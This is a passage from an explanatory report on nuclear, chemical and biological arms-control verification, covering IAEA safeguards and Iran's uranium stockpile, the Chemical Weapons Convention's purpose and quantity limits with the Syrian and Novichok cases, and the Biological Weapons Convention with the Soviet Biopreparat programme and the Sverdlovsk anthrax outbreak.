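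The larger reform was the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997, which a state adopts alongside its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol must declare its nuclear material and much of the related industry. This includes uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, trade in specialised equipment, and the manufacture of enrichment machines, among them the magnetic type that Iraq built.

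Inspectors may also visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours', and can ask for access to other places to resolve a question. They can take dust samples from surfaces wherever they go. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can tell from one particle how highly enriched the uranium is. At Tuwaitha, a protocol would have let inspectors into the buildings they never entered.

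A government that hides a plant will also leave it out of its declaration, so the protocol works mainly by making a false declaration harder to keep consistent with purchase records, satellite images and dust samples. The protocol largely does not cover weapon design work that uses no nuclear material.

More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but the NPT does not expressly require one. Lawyers disagree about how much it adds. Some argue that the ordinary agreement already lets the IAEA look for undeclared activities, as Abadi's paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains, while others consider the protocol essential for that. The IAEA says in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi to its board, that without a protocol it cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" in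 Iran.

### Iran until June 2025

Before 2002, Iran's declared programme consisted mainly of a research reactor in Tehran, facilities at Isfahan and an unfinished power station at Bushehr. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two more sites, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak.

Iran had a legal defence for Natanz because it had not yet accepted the revised Code 3.1, and so did not have to report the plant until 180 days before uranium arrived. It had no such defence for what inspectors found next. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. It refurbished the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. It had also carried out plutonium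 separation experiments at a Tehran laboratory in the 1990s. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran insists that its programme has always been peaceful.

Civilian status helped Iran far more than it had helped Iraq or North Korea. Once the world knew about Natanz, Iran put the plant under safeguards and continued building it, citing Article IV. The economic case for the plant was weak, since Iran's only operating power reactor, at Bushehr, uses Russian fuel. But the treaty arguably permitted the plant, so other governments had to rely on sanctions and negotiation.

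Inspectors' access in Iran varied with the state of diplomacy. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, and again from 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Abadi cites an estimate that the deal's limits on enrichment and stockpiles kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. As the deal broke down, Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the revised Code 3.1 in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% two months later.

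Iran enriched uranium to 60% openly, in declared plants. The IAEA estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The estimated total contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for some ten weapons, and Iran had already done nearly all of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. It also had 184 kilograms enriched up to 20% and six tonnes enriched up to 5%. Safeguards gave other governments accurate, regular reports on this stockpile but did not limit its size or enrichment level.

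### Iran since the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day.

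The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three facilities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran renounced the agreement in November. By February 2026 Iran had nevertheless let inspectors visit nearly every undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September.

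The figure of 440.9 kilograms is therefore almost eighteen months old, although under the IAEA's guidelines inspectors should check this type of material every month. Iran stored some of the material in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February, when ThePrint reported on the agency's findings, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the highly enriched uranium had survived the 2025 strikes. That month the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. It asked to inspect the site, without success.

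The agency's report of 13 November 2026 gives no newer measurement. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the report describes the IAEA as "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. The IAEA also cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency lacks the evidence to draw that conclusion, which does not mean that it has found a diversion.

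Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections. It told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again, but reaffirmed its commitment to safeguards once conditions allow (Associated Press). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the board's November meeting that inspectors faced no technical obstacle to returning, and complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile "for a year and a half" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

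The board had already voted on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. An Iranian spokesman said that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). That is a fair account of the lost access, but it cannot explain the finding of 12 June 2025, which concerned undeclared sites and came a day before the first strike. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Council, so such action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

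Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. In September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the parliament's presiding board (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Its sponsor argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from more senior officials, but that he thought it should leave once it had a nuclear weapon. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports both remarks. By mid-November a senior MP was calling withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Iran remains a party, but it could follow North Korea's path with much more enriched uranium than North Korea had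 plutonium in 2003, if it can still reach the material.

### Whether civilian programmes make weapons more likely

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are famous because they went wrong, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often a civilian programme leads to a weapons programme. Researchers have studied that question by comparing many countries over decades, and their findings conflict.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. Even apparently innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that no civilian nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof"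 and urged suppliers to reconsider their willingness to provide it.

The same journal published an exchange between Fuhrmann and four critics the following year (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics, linked proliferation in a 2010 book to a much narrower kind of help, the supply of bomb designs and enrichment or reprocessing technology. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's own technical aid to member states. By Miller's account, it found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. If so, IAEA aid may contribute to the proliferation that the agency works to prevent.

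Miller asked instead whether building nuclear power stations makes a country more likely to seek weapons. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and left out research reactors. The data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. To reduce the risk of mistaking cause for effect, he looked at whether countries with an energy programme in one year were more likely to start a weapons programme in the next.

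| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

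The top row seems to support Fuhrmann. But countries that build power stations are also richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build in any case. Miller therefore used logistic regression, which models the odds of an event while holding other factors constant:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·E + (other factors)

Here p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in a given year, and E is 1 if it has an energy programme and 0 if not. An energy programme multiplies the odds of starting a weapons programme by e^b. Without controls for wealth and industry, b was about 1.0, so the odds were 2.7 times as high. With those controls, the multiplier fell to 1.4 and was statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value for no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Seven of the nine versions of the model gave a negative b, and none of the nine gave a clear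 effect in either direction.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they may appear, because weapons programmes are rare. Miller's percentages imply only about 15 starts in the whole dataset, four of them in countries with energy programmes. One of the four is Iran, where construction of the power station had stalled when weapons work began, and dropping Iran reduces b from 1.0 to 0.76. When Miller counts only operating reactors, countries with them look less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without them, but this rests on a single start in 592 country-years. If operating reactors doubled the risk, we would expect about three starts, and chance would still produce one or none about a fifth of the time. Miller acknowledges the limited statistical power. He has good evidence that power stations don't have a very large effect, but he can't rule out a moderate one.

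Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Iraq never built a nuclear power station, so Miller classes it as having a weapons programme but no energy programme. He classes North Korea the same way and considers Iran a doubtful case. Yet all three received foreign reactors and training, the kind of help that Fuhrmann studied. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller objects that testing the effect of nuclear know-how in general is close to circular, because nobody can build a bomb without it. The objection is partly right, but suppliers still need to know how much their help adds. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements.

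The two findings are compatible. Training and fuel-cycle technology make a bomb easier to build, while power stations bring political constraints that can offset the technical help they give. Miller identifies two such constraints, scrutiny and dependence on foreign suppliers.

The evidence on scrutiny comes from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons. Analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country also had an energy programme, but much more likely to overestimate it. They were right about equally often, 37% of the time against 33%. An energy programme therefore seems to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. The sample contains only assessments the government chose to declassify. The Iraqi case suggests that a state may do better to work in secret without building power stations.

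Dependence on suppliers matters because most power reactors need enriched fuel, which few countries make. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons, but came to rely on American heavy water and then on American enriched uranium. It could not use either for a bomb without endangering its electricity plans, which was one reason it gave up seeking weapons. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands because the United States controlled the fuel for reactors that would soon supply half the island's electricity. The United States and Canada made similar threats to South Korea. Miller cautions that all these countries were American allies or friends, and so unusually open to American pressure.

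Dependence is a much weaker restraint once a country can make its own fuel. South Africa, India and Pakistan each used an energy programme to justify building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and each then used such plants to make material for weapons.

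## The Chemical Weapons Convention: permitted purposes limited by type and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals only in types and amounts that fit the purpose their owner claims, whereas the NPT sets no limit on how much uranium a state may enrich for a peaceful purpose. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections.

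### The general purpose criterion

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon by purpose, because industry uses too many poisons to ban them all. Chlorine, which killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, now disinfects drinking water. Phosgene, which killed many more in the same war, is used to make plastics. Under Article II(1), every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Even then, it is lawful only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

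A government that keeps chlorine at a waterworks to treat water meets both of the convention's conditions, because the purpose is permitted and the type and quantity of the chemical fit that purpose. If the government plans to drop the same cylinders from helicopters, they are chemical weapons. A government that holds 500 tonnes of mustard gas "for medical research" fails the quantity condition, because no research needs that much. Inspectors can measure a stock and ask what it is for.

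Article II(9) lists four groups of permitted purposes:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks and antidotes
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as the use of poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. This is nearly the reverse of the NPT, which starts from an "inalienable right" to peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention has similar wording for biological agents but sets no numerical limits and provides for no inspectors.

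### How the schedules turn purpose into numbers

The phrase "consistent with such purposes" is too vague for an inspector to apply at a factory, so the convention relies on its three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some legitimate uses but are not large-scale commercial products, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that are produced commercially on a large scale. Guidance from the UK government explains when a plant becomes liable to inspection. The last column of the table below divides the inspector-days in the OPCW's annual report for 2024 by the number of inspections that year.

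| Type of plant | Example | Liable to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Inspector-days per inspection, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | If declared | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Above 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 49 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 200 tonnes a year | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | Above 200 tonnes a year | 130 | 8 |

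The strictest rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, cover Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may make or keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which excludes ordinary industry and law enforcement. It may hold no more than one tonne of them and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

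A state normally confines production to a "single small-scale facility". Britain's is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory that inspectors visited in 2023, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. No reaction vessel at such a facility may exceed 100 litres, the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. A state may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. It may also approve facilities for research, medicine and pharmaceuticals, each making up to 10 kg a year. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine, but not for protection, is exempt from declaration and inspection.

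These limits are low by military standards. The world's declared chemical arsenals totalled 72,304 tonnes before they were destroyed. If all 193 parties held the full tonne each is allowed, together they would have less than 0.3% of that. The limits on vessels also restrict how fast a state could build an arsenal after deciding to break the treaty. The NPT has no equivalent limit on enrichment plants.

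### A laboratory under the rules

Suppose a pharmaceutical company wants to treat skin lymphoma with nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical. Governments developed it as a weapon, and in the 1940s it became one of the first chemotherapy drugs.

If the company makes 60 grams a year for research, it does not have to report this under the convention, although its government may require a licence. If its trials go well and it plans to make 2 kg a year, its government must approve the facility and send the OPCW its location and a technical description at least 180 days before work begins. The government and the OPCW must also agree on detailed inspection procedures before the facility opens.

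Each autumn the government declares how much the facility expects to make the following year, when, and for what purpose. By the end of each March it reports what the facility made, used, stored and sent elsewhere the previous year, naming the recipients within the country.

Inspectors check that the company makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical and has not diverted any of the declared one. They also check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", a test that ordinary nuclear safeguards don't include. They might compare production records with the stock on the shelves and the deliveries to hospitals. If the company made 2 kg and its patients needed 200 grams, it would have to explain the other 1.8 kg.

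The company can supply a hospital abroad only if the hospital is in another member state. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, and the receiving country may not pass the chemical on. If demand rises to 12 kg a year, another approved facility must make the 2 kg above the company's 10 kg limit, and all 12 kg count towards the country's one-tonne limit.

The parties have loosened the transfer rule once, by changing the Convention's text to add an exception for saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for diagnostic tests. Since 1999 a state has been able to send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use without waiting 30 days, though it must still notify the OPCW by the time of transfer.

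### Stockpiles and inspections

Eight states declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked the OPCW not to name it. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, and on 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

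States kept almost none of their chemical arsenals by reclassifying them as research material. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) records that states withdrew 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from their stockpiles for permitted purposes, about 0.004% of the 70,494 tonnes in the most dangerous category.

Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024 and 200 in 2025. The OPCW plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In that speech, given in March, Fernando Arias, then Director-General, warned that insecurity and rising travel costs might prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 programme.

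By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It has never announced finding a declared plant making chemical weapons during one of these inspections. This is good evidence that declared industry has not been a major route to these weapons, but weaker evidence that inspections deter cheating. Inspection reports are confidential, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at a site it had not declared.

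Libya's history suggests that, without inspections, supposedly civilian plants might be used to make weapons. In the 1980s, before the convention existed, Libya built a factory at Rabta, insisted that it made medicines, and used it to produce mustard gas. After Libya joined the convention in 2004, the parties let it convert Rabta into a real pharmaceutical plant. Member states have converted 23 of their 97 declared weapons factories to peaceful use, and the OPCW still inspects some of them.

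The convention provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. No state has ever requested one. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, retaliatory inspections of its own sites, and exposure of its intelligence sources.

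### Syria

Syria joined the convention in October 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to the Associated Press (2026), weapons at 26 locations. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

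President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack in Douma in 2018. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. In November 2023 they restricted chemical transfers to Syria (OPCW, 2023), which took away part of the peaceful trade that the convention otherwise promotes.

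Inspectors gained much better access after Assad fled in December 2024. By March 2026 they had resolved seven of the 26 questions that the OPCW had raised about Syria's declarations, and they still had more than 100 sites to visit. Evidence could be lost even with a cooperative government. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and it later asked the Syrian authorities to keep them in place. When its team arrived in January 2026, Syrian officials reported that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December.

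In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. Teams confirmed in August that 42 of the aerial bombs no longer existed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The Executive Council had already authorised faster destruction on site in October 2025. On 9 July 2026 it restored Syria's rights in a decision with 66 co-sponsors, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The work may now run short of money because, as Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

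Assad's government hid bombs and rockets by leaving them out of its declaration, not by claiming a civilian purpose that the convention permits. A lower limit on research quantities would therefore have made no difference.

Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre is a less clear case. It ran the chemical weapons programme but was nominally a civilian science agency. From 2016, OPCW teams inspected it under a special mandate, outside the ordinary industry system. At its Barzah site in 2018, they found traces of a Schedule 2 chemical that could have come from a nerve agent, and Assad's government never explained them satisfactorily. This is the closest the OPCW has come to catching weapons work at a supposedly peaceful facility.

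Syria's chlorine attacks exploited the permission for peaceful uses. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, and every country needs large amounts of it, so Syria could lawfully buy it for water treatment and then divert it to weapons. The general purpose criterion made those weapons illegal, but no practical cap on civilian chlorine could have prevented them.

### Novichok

Russia declared nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last of them. Russia did not declare Novichok, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed from the 1970s.

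In March 2018 Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after spraying herself with the same poison from a discarded perfume bottle. In August 2020 another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain blames Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, and Russia denies responsibility for all the poisonings.

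No schedule listed Novichok in 2018. In 2019 the parties added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, which the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes was the first such change since the convention took effect. The additions became binding on 7 June 2020. Ten weeks later Navalny was poisoned with an agent that resembled the new entries but was not among them. Using it was still illegal, because the ban covers all toxic chemicals and the schedules only determine which ones states must routinely declare and open to inspection.

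Software could make lists of controlled chemicals go out of date faster. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described an experiment with a program they normally used to steer drug design away from toxic molecules. With a few changes, they made it search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many new compounds. The researchers made none of them. The OPCW set up a working group on AI in December 2024, and the group's report covers the prediction of molecular properties.

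The public evidence suggests that whoever made the Novichok did not rely on the convention's permissions. Russia has never claimed that it made the agent for research or protection. Nor is Russia among the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 production for 2026, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). But its absence proves little, because laboratories that make less than 100 grams do not have to declare it. A hundred grams of a nerve agent can contain thousands of lethal doses, so no workable limit on quantity would stop an assassin. The drafters chose limits that would prevent chemical warfare.

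Civilian industry may have played a larger part in the original Soviet plan. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked in the programme and exposed it in the 1990s, argued that its designers chose ingredients with ordinary industrial uses so that production could escape inspection. If he was right, the plan to use permitted chemistry as cover was made before the convention was finished.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Arias replied that using any toxic chemical to kill is prohibited, whether natural or synthetic. Chemists began making epibatidine in the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but abandoned that research because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. The convention permits such research, but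 it could not prevent the resulting knowledge from helping someone use epibatidine as a poison.

### Law enforcement, the weakest permission

The drafters did not want to stop police forces from using tear gas, so Article II(9) permits "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The convention does not define law enforcement, but it defines a riot-control agent as a chemical outside the schedules that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. Each state must tell the OPCW which chemicals it holds for riot control, but need not report how much it has or where it keeps them, so inspectors have no figures to check.

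The word "including" caused the main dispute. On a narrow reading, the law-enforcement exemption covers riot-control agents, execution drugs (some states wanted to keep lethal injection legal) and little else. On a broad reading, police may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 if the type and quantity suit the operation. The broad reading would let a state develop and stockpile powerful sedatives and practise spraying them, and this work would also be useful in war.

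Russia acted on something like the broad reading in October 2002, when about 40 Chechen militants held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Russia's health minister described it as a derivative of fentanyl, a strong opioid. British government scientists later found traces of two fentanyl derivatives, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

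The deaths showed how hard it is to control the dose of these chemicals. People breathe in different amounts depending on where they sit, so a cloud strong enough to sedate an armed man at the back of a hall may kill a hostage near the vent. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly, but not by using the gas. No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention brought a formal complaint against Russia.

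The parties took 19 years to settle whether spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is consistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. At their 2021 conference, they decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that it is not. Russia voted against. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021), 152 states attended the conference.

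The decision narrowed a permission without amending the treaty, something the NPT's parties have never managed to do for enrichment. But it covers only aerosols, so it does not affect lethal injections or drugged darts. Because it is an interpretation adopted by majority vote, a state that voted against it may dispute that it is bound. The decision also created no duty to declare stocks of these sedatives and no inspections to look for them.

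The Convention allows police to use tear gas, but Article I(5) bans it as a method of warfare, even though armies may lawfully use far deadlier weapons. Soldiers under a gas attack can't tell at once whether the gas is lethal, and they may reply with something worse. Tear gas can also drive people out of trenches and into gunfire.

This rule has failed in Ukraine. OPCW laboratories have several times found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the battlefield. Ukraine and Russia accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and the United States concluded in May 2024 that Russian forces had used riot-control agents as a method of warfare, which Russia denies. A state that already has CS grenades for its police can break the rule by sending those grenades to the front, without needing a secret factory.

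The OPCW has not identified who used the CS. Its standing mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria, and Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that extending it to another country would require a decision by the member states.

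## The Biological Weapons Convention: peaceful and protective research without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention applies nearly the same test of purpose, type and quantity as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no organisation checks whether states meet it. Under Article I, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces, parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes include making vaccines, and protective purposes include testing masks and detectors. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

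The article does not specify what quantity is justified. A laboratory testing a vaccine needs some of the organism that causes the disease, and each state decides how much is enough. A cap like the chemical convention's one tonne would be less effective for biological agents, because a state could grow a large stock from a small lawful one.

The convention does not ban research. Britain's original draft would have banned it and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). A ban on research would have been awkward because scientists who study a disease to stop it also learn things that could help someone spread it. The convention does ban development, but it doesn't say where research ends and development begins.

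A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Although each state has in practice judged its own compliance, Article I is not formally a self-judging clause, because it requires an actual justification and not just a state's belief that it has one.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the government signed the convention. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), a top-secret edict of that year ordered the creation of Biopreparat.

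Biopreparat began work in 1973, nominally as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. On paper it answered to the agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for it and a lieutenant general ran it, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes. FAS's *Biopreparat* counts some forty research and production sites, where about half the staff developed weapons and half worked on cures. The organisation's secret programme, Ferment, aimed to genetically engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland.

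Biopreparat was one part of a larger system that included laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the fullest history, puts the system's total workforce at 65,000. Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight plants were held in reserve for a major war and together could have started making thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order. No vaccine programme needs anything like that capacity. The Soviet programme broke Article I by a wide margin, rather than exploiting a vague phrase in it, and civilian status helped to hide the breach.

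The civilian work was effective cover partly because some of it was real. A vaccine factory legitimately needs microbiologists and fermenters, and visitors can watch it make vaccines.

Some of the scientists, in turn, were using the military to get funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas repeats the remark but isn't sure it is authentic. Still, a public decree in 1974 on civilian biotechnology followed the secret edict.

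Soviet officials also distrusted the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, usually claiming that universities and private companies had taken it over. This was false, but the convention provided no way to disprove it. American intelligence had added to this distrust by feeding Moscow the same falsehood through a double agent until 1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

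### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city east of the Ural mountains now called Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected a release of anthrax spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented that account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, the form people get from eating infected meat. Several of the American scientists who heard them thought the account plausible.

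One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had been asking to investigate on site since the early 1980s. He got permission only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The security police had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on a government list of families owed compensation, the names on gravestones, interviews with relatives, and notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores.

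The team found details of 77 patients, including 11 survivors, and knew both the home and the workplace of 66. Most lived and worked in the south of the city. Nine neither lived nor worked there, but five of those nine had attended daytime classes for military reservists at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they probably breathed in the spores during the day that week.

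Meselson and colleagues then mapped where each of the 66 would have been during the day. Sixty would have been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

Weather records from the local airport show that between the reservists' arrival and the first illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings. An escape of spores from Compound 19 on 2 April explains nearly all of this pattern, which bad meat could not have produced.

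The study established where the anthrax came from but could not show why the army had it. Officers from the facility told Russian journalists that they had been developing a better vaccine, which Article I allows. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979 and was by then Russia's president, said that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Even in that remark, he did not say whether the work was for attack or defence.

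### Defectors and inspections in Russia

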